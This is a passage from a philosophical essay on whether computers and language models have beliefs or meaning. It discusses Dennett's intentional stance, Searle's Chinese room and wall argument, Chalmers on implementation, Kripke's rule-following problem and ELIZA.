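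Mathematicians have proved that gliders and eaters could in principle make up a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation, including a chess program. Dennett quotes an estimate that such a machine, including parts for copying itself, would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be three kilometres wide. To find the next chess move, someone who saw only cells would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she knew that the pattern was playing chess, she could look for White's best move in her head and predict that the program would play it. This would take only minutes, but the prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or debris might wreck the machine.

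She would also need a key showing which arrangement of cells stood for which chess move, and a fair comparison has to include the key. Dennett makes a related point about his six frames. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long, so sending a frame by name, such as "F", does not take as few bits as it seems to.

### What a font costs

The cost of a key is easy to calculate for letters. Imagine an old black-and-white display that draws every character on a grid of 8 by 8 dots. A bit map takes 64 bits for each character. A description in letters first has to include the font, which is the key. A font of 95 characters costs 95 × 64 = 6,080 bits. After that, each character costs only the 8 bits of its code. For $n$ characters, the description in letters is shorter when

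$$6080 + 8n < 64n,$$

which is true from the 109th character on.

The message IT IS RAINING has thirteen characters, including the spaces. On its own, it takes 832 bits as a bit map and 6,184 as character codes plus the full font. But a screen of 25 lines with 80 characters each takes 128,000 bits as dots and 22,080 as codes plus the font, about a sixth as many. A stuck dot adds 17 bits to specify which of the 128,000 dots it is. So the letters are a real pattern in the dots by Dennett's test, even on a faulty screen.

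They would be just as real if the screen were showing a stored picture of text. The test applies to whatever data an observer has collected, and these data leave out what happens when someone changes the font or searches for a word.

Attributing beliefs takes even more data. Adding "and the program believes that it is raining" to the description of the screen makes the description longer without making any dot easier to predict, because the simple rules for the fixed-line and sensor programs already capture every pattern that a belief could.

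A language model might be different. Suppose someone tells it that it is pouring outside, then asks it hundreds of questions, such as whether to take an umbrella, whether the washing will dry and whether the cricket will start on time. Attributing to the model the single belief that it is raining hard, together with common knowledge about rain, might let us predict the gist of nearly all its answers. We could not predict their exact words, but Dennett never claims that the stance lets us do that. He says we can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be able to predict with confidence that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

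An observer can count two differently worded answers as the same advice about umbrellas only by reading them as meaningful English. The description in terms of beliefs therefore depends on a description in terms of sentences, much as the letters depended on a font. The belief description also has to save effort on real models, which make errors, and we cannot tell from the letter arithmetic whether it does.

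### The two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (2010) imagines a regularity that nobody can explain without mentioning what some signals mean. A long wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, a and b, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever scientists studying the boxes press a, the red light flashes, and whenever they press b, the green light flashes. In a few billion trials, the amber light never seems to come on.

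The scientists expect to find two different pulses in the wire. Instead, every press sends a string of 10,000 bits, and the strings are all different. Box B contains an ordinary computer, and the scientists can trace any string through it step by step to the light that comes on. But they can't tell which light a new string will produce just by looking at it. If they change a single bit in a string from box A, the amber light nearly always comes on. Box A contains another ordinary computer, of a different make and with a different program. The scientists now understand every event, but they still don't know what the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

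Then the builders, Al and Bo, arrive and explain how the boxes work. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about everything from baseball to biology, and with rules for deriving more. Button a makes box A choose a sentence that counts as true in its store, put it into English and send it as character codes. Button b makes it send a false one. Box B translates the English into its own language and checks it against its own store. It flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that is not a proper English sentence. The scientists can now make as many strings that produce a red flash as they like, for example by coding "Houses are bigger than peanuts", and can get a green flash with "New York is the capital of Spain".

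"Something that box B believes", if we allow the word, fits the lights better than "something true", since some of Al and Bo's facts have turned out to be wrong. Dennett accepts that the red strings must also share some property that has nothing to do with meaning, because the computers respond only to bits. But nobody could state that property or use it to make a new red string, whereas a child could make one by thinking of something true.

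A sceptic could explain from the design stance that box B flashes red when its program can derive the translated sentence from its store. This explanation is correct and doesn't use the word "belief". But to predict the light for "Whales don't fly", she would have to search an enormous store, while anyone who knows about whales can predict it at once. Her explanation of a single box also doesn't explain why two boxes with different programs agree, which they do because Al and Bo took their facts from the same world.

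The story is better evidence for meaning than for machine belief. Al and Bo supplied the facts and chose English as the code, so the lights may reveal their beliefs rather than the boxes', as some of the philosophers in the story say. Dennett replies that it would make no important difference if Bo were inside box B operating the lights, because Bo's brain also runs on physical processes that don't respond to meaning. He must also reject original content for this reply to answer people who think that Bo, unlike the box, has content of his own.

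The same kind of explanation works for ordinary signs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks us to compare a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a New York restaurant with the same sign in Tokyo. To predict how many people each sign will draw in, we need to know how many passers-by can read it. The colour of the lettering matters much less.

### Thermostats and lecterns

A theory that counts chess computers as believers may have to count nearly everything as a believer. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking as his example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the intentional stance predicts the lectern's behaviour correctly.

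Dennett answers that we learn nothing from taking the intentional stance toward the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up the belief and the desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. By this standard, the fixed-line program is like the lectern. We could say that it believes it is always raining and wants everyone to know, but we would say so only because we had already seen what it prints.

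The thermostat does slightly better, and Dennett accepts it as the most minimal case of a system with beliefs. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even these overstate what it has, because the same device with different connections could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So its belief is only that something is too far in one direction. The sensor program has the same weakness. If someone moves its sensor from the roof to a bath, it will print IT IS RAINING whenever the bath is full.

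Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Its makers give it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It chooses its own fuel and finds a reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of jobs it could do without extensive changes, until in practice only one interpretation of its inner states makes sense. Dennett finds no point in this progression where real belief begins, and he places human beings further along it.

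Even after this reply, many readers are unhappy about ascribing beliefs to something as simple as a thermostat. McCarthy, who also ascribed beliefs to thermostats, held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct if done conservatively. He wanted to constrain the practice with two kinds of definition. One kind gives a term its meaning within a theory that fits the machine only approximately. The other, which he called a second-order structural definition, is used to assess a whole scheme for reading beliefs from a machine's states, so that nobody has to defend each belief separately.

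Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, which rules out attributing beliefs to the thermostat. Talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the condition, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement and there is nothing for beliefs to unite. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition, because the situations in which it acts have only one thing in common, which is that the animal can do something to get food.

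Because animals make mistakes, Bennett allows that some of the situations need only resemble ones in which the animal could get food. The same reasoning helps to decide what an animal believes or wants. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want the others to climb a tree, or to think that a leopard is near. If it cries whenever any of several responses to a leopard would be useful, and not only when climbing would be, this supports the second interpretation, because what the cases have in common is the leopard.

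The sensor program fails Bennett's condition because it has only one kind of input and one kind of output. The fixed-line program fails too. A language model that had taken in the news of rain might pass, because questions about umbrellas, washing and cricket share no words that would trigger the answers, and the answers share no wording either. The explanation "It predicts the next token" doesn't unify these cases, because it fits anything the model might print.

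Dennett and Bennett disagree about the thermostat, but their views are closer than that disagreement suggests. Bennett notes that Dennett sometimes stops attributing a belief to something when a much simpler mechanical explanation turns up. Both treat having beliefs as a matter of degree. Bennett adds that a thing can be too low on the scale to count as having beliefs at all, which gives him a reason to exclude the thermostat, whereas Dennett says only that the thermostat is not very interesting.

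### Realist, instrumentalist or neither?

An instrumentalist about beliefs regards them only as a useful tool for prediction, while a realist holds that there are facts about who believes what. Dennett's early writing sounds instrumentalist. In 1971 he said we could call what we ascribe to a chess computer "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he wrote that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but that its success or failure is a perfectly objective fact.

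Dennett was answering an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict everything people do, particle by particle, without thinking about beliefs. To them we would be like thermostats. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, it seems we are believers only to creatures who can't predict us by physics alone.

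Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's finger as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss the fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour, bringing his boss to dinner and buying wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian gets the same result by calculating every junction and near-collision on the route, and cannot understand how the human did it.

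The reply shows that the pattern doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. It does not show that beliefs are items inside the head, and Dennett doesn't intend it to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people's behaviour has the pattern it does because sentence-like structures in the brain have the same pattern. Dennett illustrates an alternative with another set of dots. He starts with five blurred clusters of black. A computer then repeatedly picks three vertically aligned dots at random and gives all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars gradually appear, although no step draws one. Definite beliefs might likewise show up in behaviour without equally definite structures in the brain. Dennett thought that some version of Fodor's hypothesis might well prove true, but that the reality of beliefs did not depend on it.

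Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett answers by pointing to its record of successful prediction. He argues that people have got rich by selling astrology but not by betting on it, whereas people base their plans on one another's beliefs every day and usually succeed. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett replies that a more accurate account of the brain may be so cumbersome that it is hardly an improvement on the bit map.

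Dennett calls his position mild realism, and many realists would reject its implication that two conflicting interpretations of a person's beliefs can both capture real patterns. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have a complete interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both men predict her behaviour well over the years, but they attribute different beliefs to her and sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each treats his failed predictions as noise. If neither can improve his interpretation by studying where it failed, Dennett says, there is no deeper fact about which beliefs are really Ella's.

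This is hard to accept for people who think that Ella must either believe a thing or not. But it follows from Dennett's test for patterns, since two different short descriptions can fit the same noisy data equally well. Bennett agrees that when no evidence could decide between two attributions, we should not suppose that one of them is nevertheless right. He suggests asking two questions where others ask one: how seriously to take statements such as "Ella believes that it is raining", and whether there are objects called beliefs. The statements might deserve to be taken seriously even if the noun "belief" is misleading. Bennett also advises Dennett to drop the word "stance", because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is.

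In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), the computer scientist Allen Newell described knowledge as a layer of a computer system, directly above the layer where programs manipulate symbols. At that layer an agent has goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it follows a single law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it chooses that action. An observer can use this law to predict what the agent will do without knowing how the machine stores its knowledge. Newell's account supports the same sort of prediction as Dennett's, but it treats knowledge as a feature of the machine, like the layers in the last section, whereas Dennett starts from the observer's choice of strategy.

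At the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks whether his view is a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, and declines to answer because he thinks the view is clearer than either label. That is fair, as long as nobody mistakes the view for the claim that beliefs depend only on the observer, since observers can choose which pattern to use but not whether it works.

### What interpretationism asks of a language model

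We can apply Dennett's view of belief directly to the language model. To believe that it is raining, on this view, is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. An intentional system is one whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety. This is a demanding form of interpretationism. The interpretation must cover a great deal of behaviour, not just one apt reply about the weather, and must predict it better than rival interpretations do.

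More than one interpretation usually fits a model's behaviour. Suppose a user tells the model that the sky has cleared, and the model stops recommending an umbrella. It may now believe that the rain has stopped, or it may still believe that it is raining but want to agree with the user. Both interpretations predict the same reply to the next question about umbrellas, but they may predict different replies if the user later asks for a frank assessment, or if the model has to choose between pleasing the user and getting a forecast right. An interpretationist would keep looking for such cases. If the interpretations still did equally well after every possible test, the interpretationist would say of the model what Dennett says of Ella.

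This procedure does not require finding beliefs inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, but on Dennett's view the dispositions come first. Once the intentional stance works on something, we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and a state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour. The inner states can explain why the stance works, but they cannot show that a system on which it works lacks beliefs.

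Critics reply that a machine could pass every behavioural test and still lack real intentionality. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, answers with the example of Cog, a humanoid robot that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building. They planned to give it eyes, arms, hands and sensors for touch and a kind of pain, and to let it learn through a long infancy. Dennett says that telling them Cog will lack "intrinsic intentionality" is no use unless the critic can show what would go wrong as a result, for example that Cog would blunder about or destroy itself. If Cog could notice a thorn in its finger, recognise it as bad and quickly pull it out, the engineers would have little reason to worry that it lacked something nobody can describe.

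The challenge works well against anyone who claims that the missing ingredient affects what a machine can do, but it has less force against a critic who never claimed that. A forged banknote may buy the same groceries as a genuine one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. Dennett must hold that belief is different, and that it depends only on the pattern in a system's actual and possible behaviour. He must therefore grant beliefs to any machine with the right pattern, even one that looks up each reply in an enormous stored list, if such a machine could exist.

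## The view that readers supply the meaning

Dennett's critics often suspect that he credits machines with meaning that comes from the people around them. IT IS RAINING means that it is raining because English speakers use the words that way. On this view, the program that prints the line adds no more to its meaning than a printing press adds to a novel's.

Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, supports this view by distinguishing four claims people make when they say that a mark means something.

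| Claim about the mark | What makes it true | An example with IT IS RAINING |
|---|---|---|
| A convention gives it the meaning. | Speakers of a language interpret such marks that way. | English speakers use these words for rain. |
| Its author meant it that way. | Someone produced it with that intention. | The engineers who installed the rain sensor wanted to warn visitors. |
| Somebody takes it that way. | A reader actually interprets it so. | A visitor reads the line and goes back for her umbrella. |
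| It could have that meaning in principle. | Some possible scheme pairs the mark with the meaning. | Under a code that nobody uses, the line means that the library shuts at six. |

The last claim is true of any mark and any meaning, so we learn very little from it. The others all depend on what people think or do. Thoughts seem different. John can think about his wife Mary without a convention that makes his thought about her, and without intending to. Horst concludes that "means" expresses one property when we apply it to marks and another when we apply it to thoughts. He adds that we can explain the meaning of marks only by mentioning thoughts, because conventions and intentions consist partly of what people think.

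This is a good argument that the printed line has derived content, but it doesn't show that the program has no beliefs. A woman who says "it is raining" also uses words that get their meaning from English speakers, and nobody infers that she has no belief about the weather. To show that the program has no beliefs, we need an argument about what happens inside the machine.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored general information about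 restaurants, and some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which other shapes. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call the rules "the program", but he knows none of this. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs as follows:

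1. A computer running a program handles symbols only by their form, according to rules.
2. The man in the room follows the same rules, so he has everything that the program could give a computer.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough to make anything understand Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the program, so Searle (1990) states it more generally in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. Programs consist of syntax, or form, while minds have semantics, or content. Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind. In The New York Review of Books, he also concludes that an artefact with mental contents would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

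Searle also concludes that whatever content a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users, but his four steps do not establish this. He accepts that some machines think, since brains are machines, and he compares asking whether other materials could think to asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. So a particular computer might have content because of something other than its program. The Chinese room is no evidence against that, although Searle sees no reason to believe it.

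Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he calls the systems reply. They argued that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

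Something inside the man in Searle's Chinese room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Similarly, a software console can write characters although the processor that runs it has no instruction for doing so. Searle objects that a Chinese subsystem would know only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle", whereas the English-speaking part of the man knows that the stories are about hamburgers. This fairly describes what the man knows about the symbols, but Searle's critics deny that it is all the system knows.

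Searle is right, however, that defenders of the systems reply assume what they need to prove. Their only reason for saying that the system understands Chinese is that it runs a suitable program and gives suitable answers, and he designed the example to question whether that is enough. He warns that by their standard his stomach might count as understanding something, since at some level of description it processes information too. Dennett's test would exclude the stomach, because attributing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict digestion. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it gives no independent reason to think that the system does.

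Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, argues that Searle's story misleads us by making the program seem simple. Searle has to allow that the program could hold any conversation a person could, including one about why a joke is funny. Such a program would involve billions of steps, which a man with a rule book illustrates poorly. Dennett says that readers who have no idea whether such a complex system would understand the joke should not trust their confidence about the room. He does not offer the conversation as proof that computers understand. His point weakens the intuition behind Searle's argument, though Searle can still ask why more steps of the same kind would matter.

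Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving arms. Searle replies that, without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives might come from the camera and some of those he hands out might move the arms. He also points out that anyone who thinks the robot is necessary has admitted that handling symbols is not enough.

Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute mental states to it as long as we knew nothing more. He says we would withdraw the attribution once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. But learning this should change our minds only if the Chinese room argument works, and the systems reply gives us reason to doubt that it does.

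### The wall that runs a word processor

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that computers handle symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. He later decided that he had conceded too much, and claimed that a machine has symbols and programs only relative to somebody who treats its physical states as such (Searle 1990).

Searle starts from a point computer scientists like to emphasise, that a computer can be made of almost anything. A 0 and a 1 might be two voltages, or two positions of a gate that a cat pulls open by straining at its leash towards a mouse. If a physical state counts as a 0 just because somebody could treat it as one, then everything is a computer. Searle says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

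Finding such a pattern is easy if we can choose the key afterwards. Suppose one run of WordStar passes through a thousand different states. The molecules in the wall are also arranged differently from one moment to the next. We can take a thousand of these arrangements in order and pair the first with WordStar's first state, the second with its second, and so on. Under that key, the wall has just run WordStar. This resembles the weakest of Horst's four claims, since it requires only a possible scheme.

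Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), argues that running a program takes more than this. The thing must also be disposed to do what the program requires in situations that never arise. Suppose the program has a rule $\delta$ that gives its next state for each present state and input. Let $M$ be the key that matches physical states to program states. Then for every relevant physical state $p$ and every input $i$, the following must hold:

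$$M(\text{the state that follows } p \text{ on input } i) = \delta(M(p), i).$$

When someone presses T on a computer running WordStar, a T appears in the document. The key for the wall covers only a thousand past moments. It does not specify what would count as pressing T on a wall, and we have no reason to expect that the molecules would then move into an arrangement that stood for a document with an extra T, so the wall does not meet the condition. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the program's state, such as the characters in a document, to correspond to separate parts of the machine. He found that without this requirement, a device with little more than a dial and a record of its inputs could satisfy the condition too easily.

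Dennett's test for patterns leads to the same conclusion. The key for the wall needs an entry for every moment of the run, so it saves no work, whereas the key for a laptop is comparatively short and works for millions of runs.

Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. He thinks the deeper problem remains, because people still have to assign a computational role to the machine's states. He says we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs unless somebody used them or regarded them as chairs.

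This is right about chairs, but it only partly applies to programs. People choose which voltage to call 1, but they can't choose whether the resulting description satisfies Chalmers's condition. Searle notes that we explain what happens when we press a key by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs. He compares this to explaining why a book opens with a line about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But if we know that the machine is running vi, we can predict what would happen if we pressed keys that nobody has pressed yet, whereas the book's title only identifies the words already on the page.

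### Whose description is "it prints the letter A"?

Horst separates what people contribute to a symbol from what the machine contributes. The sequences aabb and 0011 and the dance "jump left, jump left, pat your head, pat your head" all share a pattern, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. Computer memory also contains such patterns, and people adopt conventions about them. A computer can store the number two directly as the byte 00000010, or store the English word "two" as three bytes, one for each letter. Horst says that computers do store symbols in the ordinary sense, just as paper does, and that people's conventions and intentions make them symbols in both cases.

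Computers differ from paper in what they do with the patterns, and Horst introduces the term "machine-counter" to describe this. A part of a machine contains a machine-counter if the part has a limited number of possible states and its contribution to how the machine works depends on which state it is in. This definition doesn't depend on any convention. Even a drinks machine has such parts. We could adopt a convention that made their states count as letters, but Horst sees no reason to.

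The tests that distinguished the ordinary program from the one displaying a picture of an A were tests for a machine-counter. By searching the screen or changing the font, the observer found out whether the program had a character code that affected what happened, but not whether the code stood for a letter. A country with no alphabet might use the shape of an A as a road sign for campsites. People there could build an identical machine, with the same codes and fonts, to make their signs. It would pass all her tests while printing campsite signs rather than letters.

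The description "it prints the letter A" is partly about the machine and partly about people. The machine's behaviour can justify the first part. The second part is also a matter of fact, but the evidence for it is in schools and standards documents. Neither part implies that the machine believes or means anything. A single letter A usually isn't about anything, and the description involves minds only because conventions depend on them.

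Horst thinks some computer scientists have confused these two parts. In 1975 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that computer science had discovered symbols to be an important natural kind, like cells in biology. They said an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Horst accepts that this picks out an important kind of system. But he argues that a letter is a symbol because of its users, so a discovery about machine-counters is not a discovery about letters, let alone about what sentences mean.

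The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *Computational Reflections* that even describing some bits as an instruction is an intentional claim, which goes beyond the mechanical facts. He imagines a computer with its memory in two halves, one for the program and one for the data. Changing either one changes how the machine behaves. In Smith's view, we are interpreting the machine from outside when we call a change to the data "running the same program on different data" and a change to the program "running a different program on the same data", and nothing about the bits themselves requires this description.

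Smith is right about the bits, but an engineer can also examine the circuits around them. A processor uses the contents of one location to select its next operation and only adds or copies the contents of another. This difference in functional role exists before anyone interprets it. Even so, one string can have both roles. For example, the text of a Python program is data for the software that runs it and a program for the person who wrote it.

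Ordinary talk about arithmetic also involves interpretation. Numbers are abstract, so no mechanism can act on them directly. A computer works on numerals, which represent numbers, and saying that it adds two and two assumes a relation between the numerals and the numbers. Smith takes it to be obvious that people are mechanisms with meaning too, so he doesn't conclude that machines and meaning are separate. He wants a theory of computing to explain how mechanism and meaning fit together.

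### When is it a misprint?

A cloakroom machine might print a letter on each ticket, from A to Z, and then print A again on the twenty-seventh. The second A is correct if the makers designed the machine for 26 hooks and expected guests to come and go. It is a misprint if they wanted every ticket that evening to be different, though the first 26 tickets would be the same either way.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raises this sort of problem for the idea that a machine's behaviour determines which function it is meant to compute. Any real machine produces a finite number of results before it wears out, and countless rules fit those results. Machines also break down. If a worn part makes the cloakroom machine print O instead of Q, we could say that it is failing to print the alphabet, or that it is correctly printing a series with O in seventeenth place.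 To call the O a malfunction, we need to know what the machine was supposed to do, and for Kripke that depends on what its designer intended.

Chalmers's condition doesn't solve this problem. A machine that would always print O in seventeenth place satisfies the condition for a program with that rule. Reading the program's code doesn't solve it either, because the code is another set of marks that somebody has to interpret, and it may contain the designer's mistake.

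Programmers face the same issue in practice. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, discusses a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. If the program prints 4, a programmer who has adopted the definition as a specification will change the program. Someone else might find the program on a scrap of paper, run it on a few examples and guess that it computes the greatest common divisor. When she sees the 4, she will give up her guess and leave the program alone. Both people have the same program, definition and output, but the 4 is the program's mistake only for the programmer, who uses the definition as a standard.

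Short descriptions can help an observer guess the standard. "The alphabet, with an O for the Q" suggests that something went wrong at Q. But if the hosts wanted the seventeenth guest to have an O, perhaps because people kept misreading Q, then the guess is wrong and the machine did what it was supposed to do.

Kripke's argument is hard to use only against machines, because he raises the problem about people first. Someone who has learned to add has done only a finite number of sums, has made mistakes in some, and will never add most numbers. Her past behaviour fits addition, but also fits rules that differ from addition for numbers she has never added. If finite and fallible behaviour leaves a machine's meaning unsettled, it leaves hers unsettled too. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein appeals to a community whose members check one another's use of words.

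Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies a similar idea to language models. He says that tokens have no meaning until people interpret and assess them. In a conversation between a person and a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio argues that greater capability would not change this, because being a participant means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no behavioural test could show that a model has such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine one.

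This is a plausible account of who is responsible for what a model prints, but it is less convincing about belief. A dog can be wrong about where its ball is, although nobody holds it accountable for the mistake. So a model might believe that it is raining without having any standing in human conversation. An individual reader also cannot give the line whatever meaning she likes. A visitor who takes IT IS RAINING to mean that the library is shut has misread it, because its meaning depends on the conventions of English.

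### A coin machine goes to Panama

If readers give printed words their meaning, the readers' own thoughts must get their content from somewhere. Fellows and O'Hear, two critics of Dennett, argue that programs need minds to read them, so minds cannot be merely programs. At some point, they say, there must be a self that gives meaning to texts and isn't just another text.

Dennett thinks people who make this argument have overlooked a third possibility, besides an endless series of readers and a first reader with meaning of its own. He compares the argument to a puzzle about mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, which seems to imply that there have been infinitely many mammals, yet there have been only finitely many. If we trace the ancestors of today's mammals back far enough, we reach animals that were clearly not mammals, and any line between the two groups is arbitrary, so biologists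 don't look for a Prime Mammal. Similarly, Dennett says, mechanisms with no grasp of meaning can make up slightly more capable systems, which can make up others, until we reach systems that understand one another.

Searle had already attacked an earlier version of this idea. A computer multiplies six by eight by adding, adds by converting the numbers to binary, and handles binary by switching between 0 and 1. Dennett hoped to explain intelligence in the same way, by breaking it into ever simpler parts. Searle objects that even the simplest switch handles 0s and 1s only if somebody interprets its states that way, so the lowest level still needs a reader. But Dennett's explanation can start with switches that affect one another whatever anybody calls their positions, so it doesn't have to start with symbols.

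The comparison with mammals shows that meaning can exist without a sharp starting point, but it doesn't show which systems have it. Many non-mammals had no mammal descendants, and biologists can distinguish the lineage that led to mammals by features such as milk and hair. Philosophers have no agreed list of features for meaning, so even if meaning developed gradually through a series of systems, a language model might not belong to that series.

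In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett uses a vending machine to argue that human content is no more original than a machine's. An American company builds a drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, which in the United States means that it has received a quarter. If someone inserts a metal slug of the right size and weight, the machine also enters Q, and we say that it has made a mistake.

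Panama has used a coin, the quarter-balboa, that the machine can't distinguish from an American quarter. Suppose the owner moves the machine to Panama for that reason. Q now means that the machine has received a quarter-balboa, and it is mistaken if a tourist inserts an American quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about what Q means, beyond the job for which people have selected the machine. During the move, there may be no fact about what Q means.

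He then argues that our own states are in the same position. Natural selection kept our ancestors' brains because their states did useful jobs, and a state's content depends on those jobs and on the surroundings in which it does them. If someone moved us to a place full of animals that we couldn't tell from horses, the content of our "horse" thoughts might eventually shift in the same way, with no exact moment of change.

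Dennett's story does not quite make human content derived, because natural selection neither uses nor reads anything. If selection gave our thoughts their content, they didn't get it from another mind. Kenneth Aizawa and Frederick Adams were therefore right to resist the conclusion in *Defending Non-Derived Content*. But the story does count against the idea that something inside the head must fix original content, whatever the history and surroundings. If an unthinking process can produce original content in animals, then being a mechanism does not prevent a machine from having it. The coin machine doesn't have it, because people chose its job. A language model is a less clear case, since its developers choose what to train it for but not what its internal states stand for.

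### Why an impression of meaning is not enough

People are quick to see minds in things. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that some users thought understood them. It followed simple rules, searching each message for keywords and fitting parts of the message into stock replies. If a user mentioned her mother, for example, it could ask her to say more about her family.

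Freire and colleagues describe how little it takes to create such an impression. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. One explanation is that natural selection favoured false alarms, because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to recognise a real one. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the same tendency with words, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing you are talking to a computer may not stop it.

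We can state the problem as a calculation. How far an impression should raise our confidence depends on how much more often it arises when understanding is present than when it isn't:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{understanding})}{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{no understanding})}.$$

Suppose that 95 per cent of users would feel understood by a chatbot that understood them, and 90 per cent would feel understood by one that didn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so someone who started with even odds should now put the chance of understanding at a little over 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but people's reactions to triangles suggest that the second figure can be high. On the same numbers, the impression isn't evidence against understanding either. Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions of mental states to machines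 may be correct.

Readers can give a sentence its meaning by agreeing on how to use it, but they cannot create a belief by agreeing that it exists. If all the speakers of a language start to use a word for rain, it comes to mean rain. The large triangle in the animation does not become angry, even if everyone who watches agrees that it is.

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of understanding soon fades when people talk to ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance may simply produce a stronger illusion. This is a fair warning about casual chat, but conversations in which users deliberately look for failures are better evidence, because they are more likely to expose a lack of understanding. Even then, models have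 learned from enormous amounts of human conversation, so they may sound as if they understand whether or not they do.

To get better evidence that ELIZA understands her, a user has to make a prediction that could fail. If ELIZA understood that her father had died, its reply should address the contradiction when she mentions, ten minutes later, that he is coming to lunch. The prediction would fail, because ELIZA would only ask her to tell it more about her family.

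## The view that the inner process decides

A few minutes of questioning are enough to expose ELIZA. Many philosophers think that even if a program never slipped, however long and cunningly people questioned it, we would still need to know how it produced its replies before we could say whether it believed anything. They accept that behaviour is evidence, often very good evidence, of what goes on inside a system, but they deny that it settles the question.

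Searle thought that no program was enough for a mind. The philosopher Ned Block allows that a machine could be intelligent, but he describes a program that converses as well as a person does and still isn't intelligent.

### A machine that looks up its replies

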